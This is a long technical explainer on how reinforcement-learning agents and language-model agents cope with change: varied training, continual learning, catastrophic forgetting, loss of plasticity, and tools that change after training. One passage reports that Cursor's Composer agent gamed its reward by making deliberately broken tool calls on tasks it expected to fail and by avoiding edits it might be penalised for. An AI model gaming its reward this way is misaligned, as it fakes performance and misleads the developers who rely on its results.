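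Their proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and follows a deterministic policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average over a set of test tasks. Nayebi also proves that if these tasks mix several regimes, a successful agent needs memory that tracks the current regime.

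The 2025 theorem covers agents that pursue new goals in an environment whose dynamics stay the same, which is the kind of flexibility that behavioural foundation models aim for. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge. For example, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, but it needs to know this once someone intervenes on one of them.

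These results narrow the contrast between varied training and planning, because a policy that copes with enough changes must contain information about what leads to what, even without a separate model. The drone policy is a small practical example. A linear probe of its memory could predict a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio, explaining 95 per cent of the variation, although the policy was never trained to predict it.

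The theorems do not show that such a policy plans. A huge table listing the right action for each change would satisfy them too, because an observer could work out the same model from the table. The difference matters when a change falls outside the set the agent can handle. A planner can combine a corrected prediction with the rest of its model, while a table has no entry for the new case.

### Where variety runs out

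The two-exit policy shows how adaptation can make an agent do worse outside the trained range. Suppose a new building gives a reward of 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second. After the agent gets 2 on its first run, m becomes −1, and it spends the other nine runs at the worse exit. Its total reward is 11, while a policy that always took the first exit would get 20. The agent learned in training to switch exits after any reward below 3, and nothing it experiences in the new building changes that rule.

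Real policies often decline more gradually. The drone policy was trained on thrust-to-weight ratios of up to 5. In a simulator where the ratio was about 12, it stayed stable and could follow a course, but with large errors in height. When Eschmann and colleagues limited the thrust to a ratio of 5, it tracked the course very well. When LocoFormer was tested with twice as much randomisation as in training, it did better the longer it had to adapt.

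A factor that was never varied in training can matter more than a large change in a factor that was. Some of the real drones bobbed up and down, and Eschmann and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. Training had covered a wide range of masses and motors but not this delay.

The timing of changes also has to vary. If each training building stays the same for all ten runs, a policy that stops updating m after the first run gets as much reward as one that keeps updating it. Only the second policy detects when an exit stops giving reward on the sixth run. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem can guarantee an agent will make distinctions its tasks never test. An owner who expects changes during use should include them in training, as Liu and colleagues did with LocoFormer.

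Cues that stay correlated with the goal throughout training are harder to spot. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. A packing table that always stands by the east door poses the same problem as the coin in CoinRun, however much the floors, shelves and lighting vary. Varied training may even make the robot seem more reliable, because it learns to reach the east door under almost any conditions.

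The number of training environments is a poor measure of variety. A designer learns more by listing the features that might change in use and checking, for each pair, whether training ever varied one without the other. If it did not, the designer can add environments that vary them separately and hold out some combinations for testing.

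## Continuing to learn after deployment

Designers can only vary the factors that someone has thought of, so even a policy with very varied training will sometimes meet a change that its training did not cover. A fixed policy will keep making the same mistake until someone retrains it, whereas an agent that kept learning could correct the mistake from the rewards it receives in use. On this view, the main problem is that developers switch off the process that would update the cache, rather than caching itself.

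Behdin and colleagues argue that agents should keep learning after deployment wherever the best policy can't be found in advance and a trustworthy reward signal is still available. Developers typically train an agent, freeze it, and retrain it once its performance has fallen too far, and then its performance starts to decline again. TD-Gammon and the Go program AlphaGo stayed fixed while they competed. Behdin and colleagues think this worked because such environments were stable or easy to simulate, or because the agent was in use too briefly for much to change.

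A recommendation system that records clicks meets both conditions. A checkers program that has solved the game has nothing left to learn, and a robot vacuum cleaner in a private home gets too little feedback to learn from. Learning from people has its own risks. Gazi and colleagues point out that someone who receives badly chosen prompts from a health app may delete it, which ends the learning.

### What it means never to stop learning

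*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning as a problem in which none of the best agents can stop learning. The definition starts from a set of policies called a basis, such as all the policies that a given neural network could represent. A learning rule picks one policy from the basis after each new experience. An agent can stop learning if, after some possible course of events, it behaves like a single policy from the basis forever.

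Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with ten grid worlds that have different walls and rewards. At every step there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a switch to another world, and the agent sees its position but not which world it is in. One Q-learner kept its step size at 0.1, while another reduced its step size towards zero, as is common when the goal is to settle on one policy. The learner with the constant step size earned more on average over 250 runs. Abel and colleagues call this unsurprising, since any policy that suits one world is wrong in the next.

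Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis, the set of policies it is described as choosing from. The previous section described a policy that remembers one number, m, and uses it to choose between two exits. If the basis contains only "always take the first exit" and "always take the second", and the rewards keep changing, this agent keeps switching between them and so never stops learning. If the basis also includes the policy with memory, the same agent has followed one policy from the start. The difference between in-context adaptation and continual learning is therefore partly a matter of how we describe the agent. An owner still needs to know which changes the memory can handle and which require new parameters.

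### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. If this is true, even a very large network can't learn everything in advance. It can only store approximations, and the most useful approximation depends on its current situation.

For example, a robot that can store only one braking distance might work for weeks at a time on carpet, where it needs one metre to stop, and then for weeks on concrete, where it needs three. The best fixed distance is two metres, which is wrong by a metre on both floors. A robot that keeps adjusting its stored distance is right most of the time, even though neither floor ever changes.

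Some versions of the big world hypothesis impose a limit on the agent's capacity. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues that such limits can be arbitrary, and instead derives the constraint from the agent being part of the environment. This constraint applies to agents of any capacity.

The hypothesis is a good reason to doubt that any fixed policy will be perfect, but a fixed policy may still be good enough for a narrow task. Behdin and colleagues reply that even a robot arm repeating one movement will drift as its joints wear. Whether that justifies continual learning depends on how fast the wear reduces performance and how much an occasional recalibration would cost.

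### Regret against a moving target

The regret calculations in an earlier section compared an old policy with the best one after a single change. When the environment keeps changing, the comparison is with the best policy at each moment:

Regret = Σ (V*ₜ − Vₜ)

Here V*ₜ is the most any policy could earn in round t, and Vₜ is what the agent's policy earns. Theorists call this dynamic regret and relate it to the variation budget Δ, the total amount by which rewards and transition probabilities change over the whole period.

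As with a single change, the best achievable value changes little when the budget is small. *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) proves this for tasks where an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest cost.

Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, cite an algorithm whose regret over T iterations is at most about

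H (S A Δ)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps the agent plans for. This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Dividing by T gives the average regret, which is proportional to the cube root of Δ/T, the average rate of change. If the environment changes eight times more slowly, the bound on average regret halves. If changes keep coming at the same rate, the bound never falls to zero, however long the agent runs.

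Every agent must lose some reward, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that one of two options has an average reward 0.1 higher than the other, that the better option is redrawn at random every 100 runs, and that rewards vary randomly by about 1 from run to run. With this much noise, detecting a difference of d takes about 1/d² observations, which here is 100. By the time the agent knows which option is better, the answer may have changed. It therefore picks the worse option in up to half of its runs and loses about 0.05 per run.

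This difference is close to the worst case, because a larger one would be easier to detect and a smaller one would reduce the reward less. It also explains the cube root. The rewards change by about 0.1 every 100 runs, or 0.001 per run, and the cube root of 0.001 is 0.1, roughly the size of the loss.

### How much of the past to keep

An agent in a changing environment has to decide how long to trust old data. The simplest method is a sliding window, which averages the last n observations and ignores the rest. Suppose the reward at an exit varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 and also drifts steadily in one direction. Like a small step size, a long window reduces the noise but lags behind the drift. The typical error in predicting the next reward is

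√( 1/n + (drift × (n + 1)/2)² )

| Visits in the window | No drift | Drift of 0.001 per visit | Drift of 0.01 per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 27 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 126 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 5.01 |

Without drift, averaging over more visits is always better. With drift, the best window is the last 27 visits for the faster drift and the last 126 for the slower one. An agent that averages its last thousand visits under the faster drift is off by about five times the noise in a single observation.

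Another method is to discount old data gradually, which a learner with a constant step size already does. With a step size of α, the latest observation gets weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), and so on. For a steady drift, this gives the same noise and lag as a window of 2/α − 1 visits, or 19 visits when α is 0.1. The Q-learner whose step size shrank towards zero in Abel's experiment in effect had a window that kept growing.

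A third method, the restart, discards everything the agent has learned and begins again. It suits large, sudden changes. Suppose the reward drops by 3 overnight. Ten visits later, a 27-visit window still contains 17 old observations, so its average is 1.9 too high. An agent that restarted when the reward dropped has a typical error of 0.32. But a restart also erases knowledge that is still correct, and the agent has to work out when to restart. Some algorithms restart once they detect enough accumulated change.

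### The cost of updating after one change

The planning section described how a single correction to a world model can alter choices everywhere. Working out those changes may be hard even though the correction itself is easy. Suppose many routes in a warehouse pass through one door, and the door starts to jam. Only two probabilities in the model change, because the robot gets through less often and stays where it is more often, but the best route to almost any shelf may now be different.

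Papadimitriou and Peng proved that, in the worst case, updating a solution after a small change to the dynamics takes about as long as solving the problem again. They considered the smallest possible change, which moves probability from one next state to another after a single action in a single state. Over a long series of such changes, an algorithm that keeps even a rough estimate of the starting state's value up to date needs time almost proportional to S × A × H (states × actions × steps) per change. For a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, this is on the order of a billion operations.

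The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that, roughly, no method can solve the hardest logic puzzles of a certain kind much faster than trying every combination. Adding a new action takes much less computation than changing an existing one, because the time it requires depends on the planning horizon and the desired accuracy instead of the number of states. A new action can raise a state's value but never lower it.

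Most real changes are probably far less disruptive than those in the proof. Still, the result rules out any method that is both quick and accurate after every small change, and Papadimitriou and Peng take it as a sign that restarting may sometimes be better than updating.

### Matching drivers at Lyft

Companies already run agents that keep learning after deployment. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft's matching system learns the value of having a driver in a given place at a given time, which is what an average driver there can expect to earn over the following hours. If two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am and go on to earn $300 and $150, the value is $225.

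Every few seconds, the system collects all waiting passengers and available drivers and gives each possible pair a score. Leaving out discounting and cancellations, the score is

fare + value at the destination − value at the driver's current position

Suppose a driver's current position is worth $60. A $30 trip to a place worth $50 scores 20 (30 + 50 − 60), while a $35 trip to a place worth $35 scores 10. The system picks the set of matches with the highest total score, then updates the values by temporal-difference learning. When drivers became scarce in Miami on New Year's Eve, the values rose above those of the previous week, then fell again a few days later.

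Lyft tested the system by switching it on and off in each region for a month, because if only half its users had been assigned to it, both halves would have shared the same drivers. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so each period had to last more than four hours. With the new system, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13 per cent, and passengers cancelled 3 per cent less often. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year and introduced the system everywhere in 2021.

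The experiment shows that a large business can profitably run a continually learning agent, but not how much of the profit came from continual learning. Lyft compared the new system with its previous one, which did not account for the long-term value of a driver's position. A system with the same values, learned in advance and then frozen, might have captured much of the gain. Lyft also estimated values with a simple weighted sum because a neural network would have been less transparent, so the experiment provides no evidence about the problems that neural networks have with continual learning.

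### Cursor's two-hour cycle

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. According to Behdin and colleagues, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers train it on whether users accept its suggestions. The training method needs data from the current policy, so every one and a half to two hours Cursor releases a new version, collects responses and trains again. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. These figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted ones.

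Cursor uses a similar process for Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after checking it for regressions. In a comparison between versions, the newer version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent it 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

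Composer also learned to exploit its reward. The developers had been discarding examples in which it called a tool incorrectly, so it learned to avoid penalties by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing how they calculated the reward. Continual learning keeps a policy up to date with the measured reward, so flaws in the measure matter more.

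Tab and Composer are fixed between releases, so their results support frequent retraining as much as continuous learning. Behdin and colleagues consider the difference partly one of degree. The improvements might also have occurred in an unchanging environment, because real users provide better training data than simulated ones. To measure the benefit of keeping up with change separately, Cursor would have to freeze one version and see how far it fell behind.

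### How a network forgets

Catastrophic forgetting spoiled DreamerV2's predictions in one version of the LoCA test. It happens because a neural network uses the same parameters for many situations. A learner that stores its values in a table avoids the problem by updating one entry at a time. Researchers first noticed catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it still affects modern language models.

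A model with two parameters is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a robot estimates the value of entering an aisle as

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The input x₁ is 1 in both aisles, while x₂ is 1 in aisle A and 0 in aisle B. Both weights start at zero. The robot first learns that aisle A is worth 1, which raises each weight to 0.5. It then trains only in aisle B, which is worth −1. Since x₂ is 0 there, only w₁ changes, and it falls to −1. The robot's estimate for aisle A is now −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, although that aisle has not changed and the robot has not returned to it.

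The model could have represented both values, since w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 2 would have been right for both aisles. Training on a mixture of data from the two aisles would have produced these weights. Many remedies for forgetting therefore replay old data alongside the new. Others restrict how far training can change the parameters or the model's output.

### How a network stops learning

Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks. In each task, a network used 1,200 pictures to learn to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. On early tasks, it classified up to 88 per cent of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was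 close to or below that of a simple linear model.

In a second experiment, a larger network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. After 40 kinds it began to do worse, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Pictures of earlier objects stayed in the training data, so forgetting cannot explain the result.

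The third experiment used a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO. Every two million steps, Dohare and colleagues changed the friction between its feet and the floor. The robot walked well until the first change and then did worse after each one. More surprisingly, it also failed when the friction stayed the same. Its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every run. Although the environment was stable, the robot's changing behaviour kept changing its training data. In this case, it would have been right to stop training before the collapse.

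One cause is that units in the network go dormant. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit outputs zero for every input the network receives, ordinary training stops changing the weights leading into it, so it may never recover. Other units come to duplicate each other. The weights also tend to grow, so an update of a given size changes them proportionally less.

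Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, recycles units that contribute little. It adds four steps to each ordinary training update:

1. Estimate how useful each unit is. Multiply the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and keep a running average in which the newest result counts for 1 per cent.
2. Exclude units that were reset recently, since they have not had time to become useful.
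3. At a very low rate, choose the least useful of the remaining units. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the last layer had 512 units and replaced about one every 200 updates.
4. Give this unit new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero. The unit can now learn something new, but it has no immediate effect on the network's output.

This prevented the loss of plasticity in both picture experiments. The walking robot also kept learning with little or no loss, although it also needed L2 regularisation, which keeps weights small. L2 regularisation alone was often enough to preserve plasticity in the experiments with pairs of objects. Several popular training methods, including the Adam optimiser, made the loss of plasticity worse.

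Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur when there are few tasks. In a further test, the largest networks lost less plasticity than small ones but still lost some. They did not study large language models systematically because it would have been too expensive. An owner can check for plasticity loss as the second experiment did, by training a fresh network on the same data from time to time. If the fresh network does better, the old one is losing its ability to learn.

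### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Forgetting is also a problem for language models, at a much larger scale, because developers train them on text and then fine-tune them for particular tasks. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers, while reinforcement learning has it produce its own answers and learn from their scores.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning does less damage to a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained a language model with three billion parameters on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They repeated this with dozens of training settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning, but fell substantially with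 supervised fine-tuning as the model improved on the new task.

The explanation that Shenfeld and colleagues propose is that reinforcement learning moves the model less. They measure the distance with the KL divergence,

KL = Σ π₀(y) log [ π₀(y) / π(y) ]

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives the first 60 per cent of the time, the second 20 per cent, and a wrong one otherwise. Reinforcement learning might reduce wrong answers to 1 per cent and keep the ratio between the correct ones, for a divergence of 0.43. Supervised training on examples that mostly use the second answer might give 9, 90 and 1 per cent. This model is just as accurate, but its divergence is 1.44.

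The divergence on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small test with images of digits, and 71 per cent in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels would change the small model least. When they used these labels for supervised training, the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore seems to come from learning answers that are already likely under the old model, regardless of the training method.

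Later results partly support this. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that several models lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions after reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning preserved more of one model's internal circuits than supervised training did, but the model learned the new task more slowly. The paper also suggests that KL divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting.

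The choice of example answers matters too. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised training caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a Qwen model, probably because the examples came from another Qwen model. On one difficult science test, the supervised Qwen model beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

Training on many tasks in sequence is a harder test, and the results conflict. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot models trained by reinforcement learning on one task after another forgot little, even without special measures to prevent it. It points out that supervised training raises the probability of a demonstrated action however low that probability was in the original model. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) also found little forgetting in such models,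 which it attributes to strong pretraining and a small amount of replayed data. But *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting in models that reason about images and text, across a more varied series of tasks.

Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting even when the training data never changes. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) explain how this happens in a common method, where a model answers each question several times and learns from the difference between each answer's score and the average. If all the answers are correct, they score the same, so the model learns nothing from that question. Other questions continue to change its parameters, and its skill on the mastered question can decline unnoticed. Training starts to correct this once some answers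 are wrong. But if every answer is wrong, the model again learns nothing from the question, and the skill may be lost permanently.

To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised training. One copy of the original model received the answers in their original order and another received them shuffled. These are the results for a Llama model that learned programming, in percentage points:

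| | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Best improvement reached on each problem | 41.8 | 37.5 |
| Part of this lost again by the end | 12.4 | 4.3 |
| Net improvement | 29.4 | 33.2 |
| Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | 71.2 | 77.6 |

The original order led to more forgetting than shuffling in all six combinations of model and subject, and to lower final accuracy in four. Shuffling isn't possible during real training because later answers don't exist yet, but earlier successes can be replayed. Replay reduced forgetting in all six cases, though final accuracy fell slightly in three. When Shen and colleagues added replay to actual reinforcement learning, models forgot less and ended with similar or better accuracy.

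### Is forgetting curable?

In 2026 Sutton and Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast with both founders, Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

The published experiments do not show whether a network trained with continual backpropagation remembers tasks it no longer practises. Dohare, Sutton and their colleagues designed them to measure loss of plasticity. In the series of object pairs, they scored the network only on its current task. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, they kept the old pictures in the training data, so the network never stopped practising on them.

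The method might reduce forgetting, because it resets only the units that contribute least and so spares the ones that store useful knowledge. But ordinary training still changes the weights of those useful units, which caused the forgetting in the two-aisle example. Resetting unused units would not have protected the value of aisle A. The "ideas behind" the method could also include ways of protecting useful weights, but these would need their own test. A network would have to learn a long series of tasks without replaying old data, and then do well on the early ones.

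Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that large pretrained models can often avoid forgetting, especially if they learn from their own answers or replay some old data. The amount of forgetting still varies between tasks and models, so an owner should keep a set of old tasks and test the agent on them after every update.

An agent in a changing environment also needs to forget some things. Replaying past successes could preserve an outdated habit, just as old samples interfered with DreamerV2's learning in the LoCA test. A complete solution would have to discard outdated knowledge and keep what is still correct. The local-forgetting buffer has done this only in small tasks.

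## Language-model agents with outdated training

The language models in the previous section were still in training. Once a company deploys one as an agent to write software or book deliveries, its parameters usually stay fixed while the libraries, tools and databases it uses keep changing, so we might expect it to keep calling functions that no longer exist.

Unlike the Atari agents, a language model can reason in writing before it acts, and it can read about a change in a document or an error message. A developer can tell it, for example, that a function has a new name.

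Language models learn to adapt to information in their context by training on very varied text, much as meta-reinforcement learning produces this ability by training on varied environments. The model's parameters still favour responses that were common in the training data, so these stored responses compete with answers the same model works out from its context.

### A renamed argument

Suppose an agent sends parcels with a tool called ship_parcel. During the agent's training, the tool took an argument named "weight", in pounds. The shipping company has since switched to kilograms and renamed the argument "weight_kg". The agent's prompt, meaning all the text it receives, includes the tool's new description. The next parcel weighs 22 pounds, or about 10 kilograms.

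Suppose an agent was trained when the ship_parcel tool took weights in pounds, but the tool now takes kilograms. For a 22-pound parcel, a cached response is to send weight = 22, which the tool rejects because it no longer has a weight argument. A reasoned response is to read the tool's description, notice the new unit, and send weight_kg = 10. In a new session the next day, the agent has the same habit and has to work this out again. If it saved a note such as "ship_parcel takes weight_kg; divide pounds by 2.2", it can make the right call immediately.

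A half-corrected response copies the new argument name but keeps the old number. The tool accepts weight_kg = 22, and the customer pays for a parcel more than twice as heavy as the real one. The last column of the table shows what happens if the company later switches to grams and renames the argument again.

| Response | After the first change | After a switch to weight_g |
|---|---|---|
| Cached | weight = 22, rejected | weight = 22, rejected |
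| New name, old number | weight_kg = 22, accepted but wrong | weight_g = 22, accepted but wrong |
| Reasoned from the description | weight_kg = 10, correct | weight_g = 10,000, correct |
| Remembered correction | weight_kg = 10, correct at once | weight_kg = 10, rejected |

By the second change, the note has become a cached response itself.

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) provides evidence that wrong tool and argument names are easier to correct than wrong argument values. It tested a method that makes models pay more attention to the current tool description. On 400 requests for tools whose interface had changed, the method reduced wrong tool choices by 14 to 16 percentage points and wrong argument names by about 6, but wrong values by less than 1.

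### Code for superseded libraries

Programmers use libraries of ready-made functions, and new versions of a library remove some functions, change others and add new ones. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 such changes in widely used Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023. They asked 11 models whose training data ended before then to write a short program using each updated function. Every prompt described the change, and some also included the function's full documentation. The researchers then ran each program with the new version of the library.

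With the description alone, about 34 per cent of all programs adopted the change at least partly and ran. With the documentation, about 58 per cent did. The models did best when a different function replaced an old one (73 per cent with documentation) and worst when a function remained but changed in some detail, such as an argument (50 per cent). Ashik and colleagues suggest that these small changes conflict most with what the models have stored, because most of the old pattern still applies.

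Some failures had causes other than outdated training. Entirely new functions have no older version for a model to use, but 39 per cent of the programs written for them failed. In the most successful set-up, which added reasoning and a final check, about 32 of 2,970 programs used only the old function, while about 208 had wrong arguments, some of which may have been outdated.

Other studies found problems in older models. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that 37.4 per cent of the library calls suggested by GPT-3.5 were deprecated, meaning the library's developers advised against using them. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), GPT-4o solved 39.9 per cent of 116 problems that specified a library version, even with ten attempts at each.

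None of these results covers a model released in 2026, so they don't show whether the problem has shrunk. A newer model is trained on later library versions, but libraries keep changing after its training too, so an owner has to test it with changes made after its training date. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes a suitable test design, with one environment for older library versions and one for newer versions. Running the same program in both shows which version it was written for.

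### Tools that change after training

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. The programs that provide these tools are called MCP servers. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which has results on models from 2026, covers the version histories of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1 per cent.

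A language model then made similar changes to 123 servers over five rounds, while trying to preserve what the tools could originally do. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with the original and the changed tools. Another model scored how well they completed each task on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Model | Original tools | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 4.43 | −15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −14% |
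| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5% |

GPT-5.4 scored higher than the much older GPT-4o with both sets of tools, but lost nearly the same share of its score when switching from one set to the other. Only Opus lost much less, so robustness did not improve in general between the two generations.

These losses don't look much like cached behaviour, though. Malformed calls and wrong choices of tool hardly increased, while errors in planning and in interpreting results rose by about a third. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, it asked for all trains between the two cities. With the new ones, the agent read in the description that another tool could look up station codes, so it looked up one station in each city and missed the trains from the others.

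A test for cached behaviour needs an old tool call that no longer works. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) uses such a test in a simulated household, replacing 13 simple tools, such as "Go" and "Heat", with five broader ones. Any call in the old format returns an error.

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, by renaming arguments, leaving outdated examples in the descriptions, and adding similar-looking tools that the task did not need. The extra tools caused most of the drop in performance. An agent may therefore know a tool's new name and still fail because it has more tools to choose from.

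### Familiar puzzles with a changed rule

In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. Without him there, the wolf would eat the goat and the goat would eat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings. If the boat can hold everything at once, one crossing is enough, but a model that recites the stored solution will still answer seven.

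This resembles outcome devaluation, since the model has all the information it needs but no chance to practise. But a wrong answer could also mean that the model can't solve such problems. The tester should therefore also pose the original puzzle, to check that the model knows it, and a version of the altered puzzle disguised with unfamiliar characters and objects. If the model solves the disguised version but not the recognisable one, its stored answer to the original is probably interfering.

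*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly tested agents on tools whose descriptions had changed since training. In training, one tool multiplied a number by 0.5. In the test, its description changed the factor to 0.1, so the correct answer for 80 was 8, but an agent still using the old factor would answer 40. In another test, a tool kept its familiar name, but its description prohibited the agent from using it.

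Lv and colleagues compared two versions of the model Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on example solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. Across all the tests, the version trained on examples relied heavily on memorised tool names. The reinforcement-learning version followed the meaning of descriptions better but was bad at recognising tasks that had become impossible. They recommend adding meaningless name changes and odd tool responses to the training examples, a small-scale form of varied training.

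Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, so the experiment can't show whether the strongest models of 2026 still make this mistake. Success on famous altered puzzles wouldn't prove that they have stopped, because people discuss those puzzles online and newer models may have trained on the corrected answers. A fair test therefore needs new alterations each time.

### When stored knowledge and the prompt conflict

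A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words based on its parameters and its prompt. As a simplification, suppose that the parameters and the prompt each multiply the odds of a word. If training made "weight" 50 times as likely as "weight_kg", and the new description in the prompt multiplies the odds of "weight_kg" by 200, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the new name, so the agent uses it 80 per cent of the time. If a task needs ten such calls and the errors are independent, the agent gets all ten right only 11 per cent of the time. An agent that usually follows a correction can therefore still fail most long tasks.

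In the experiments, full documentation helped much more than a short description of the change. Agents had the most trouble overcoming an old habit when the new usage looked almost like the old one. Irrelevant tools in the prompt also made errors more likely, and the type of training mattered in Lv and colleagues' comparison.

Reasoning helps if it makes the model compare its answer with the new information. Ashik and colleagues asked their models to reason step by step before writing a program, then added an instruction to check the result against a list that included "the deprecated function does not appear" and "no invented arguments". Of all programs, these shares adopted the change and ran:

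| Prompt | Share |
|---|---|
| Description of the change | 34% |
| With full documentation | 58% |
| With documentation and step-by-step reasoning | 60% |
| With documentation, reasoning and a final check | 67% |

The check made a large difference even for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which was already trained to reason at length. Of 97 new functions, the model used 46 successfully with documentation, 44 when also told to reason step by step, and 71 with the final check. The check apparently caught many errors that remained after reasoning in advance.

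Chattopadhyay and colleagues found something similar with tool calls. On one set of tasks with changed tools, the model was right 59 per cent of the time. Telling it that a call was invalid and listing the available tools raised accuracy to only 62.5 per cent. Telling it exactly what was wrong and giving it a tidy description of the tool raised accuracy to 79.5 per cent.

The evidence on larger models is more limited. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 an added reflection step, which raised its score with the changed tools from 6.24 to 6.60, recovering about a third of the drop from its original 7.23. But there was no matching test on the original tools, so the gain may come from better performance in general rather than better adaptation.

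### Retrieving current documents

If documentation helps this much, the obvious remedy is to have the agent look it up, in five steps:

1. Find out which version of the library or tool is installed.
2. Fetch the documentation for that version, which may not be the newest.
3. Add the relevant entry to the prompt, without descriptions of tools the task doesn't need.
4. Draft the code or tool call and compare it with the documentation.
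5. Run the code or validate the call, and give the agent the specific error if it fails.

Access to a search engine does not guarantee the first two steps. In one task from *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a set of version-specific Python problems, the right function depended on the installed version. The coding assistant Zencoder failed even though it could search the internet. An agent may also never search if it has no reason to doubt what it remembers.

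In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' experiment, the fifth step, validation and repair, fixed 33 of the 45 errors that tool changes had caused in one set of tasks and 19 of 22 in another, without breaking any correct calls. The model had to process 47 per cent more tokens in the first set and 33 per cent more in the second.

But a validator can only reject calls that break the tool's rules, so it would accept weight_kg = 22 in the parcel example. Related evidence suggests that agents are also bad at noticing such errors. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of code repairs, describes an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. An owner should therefore compare some results with an independent source, such as the weight on the courier's invoice.

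### Keeping notes between tasks

An agent has to start retrieval again with each task unless it keeps what it learned. With written memory, the agent saves a lesson outside the model after a task and reads it before later tasks. But it can also apply the lesson to tasks where it doesn't hold.

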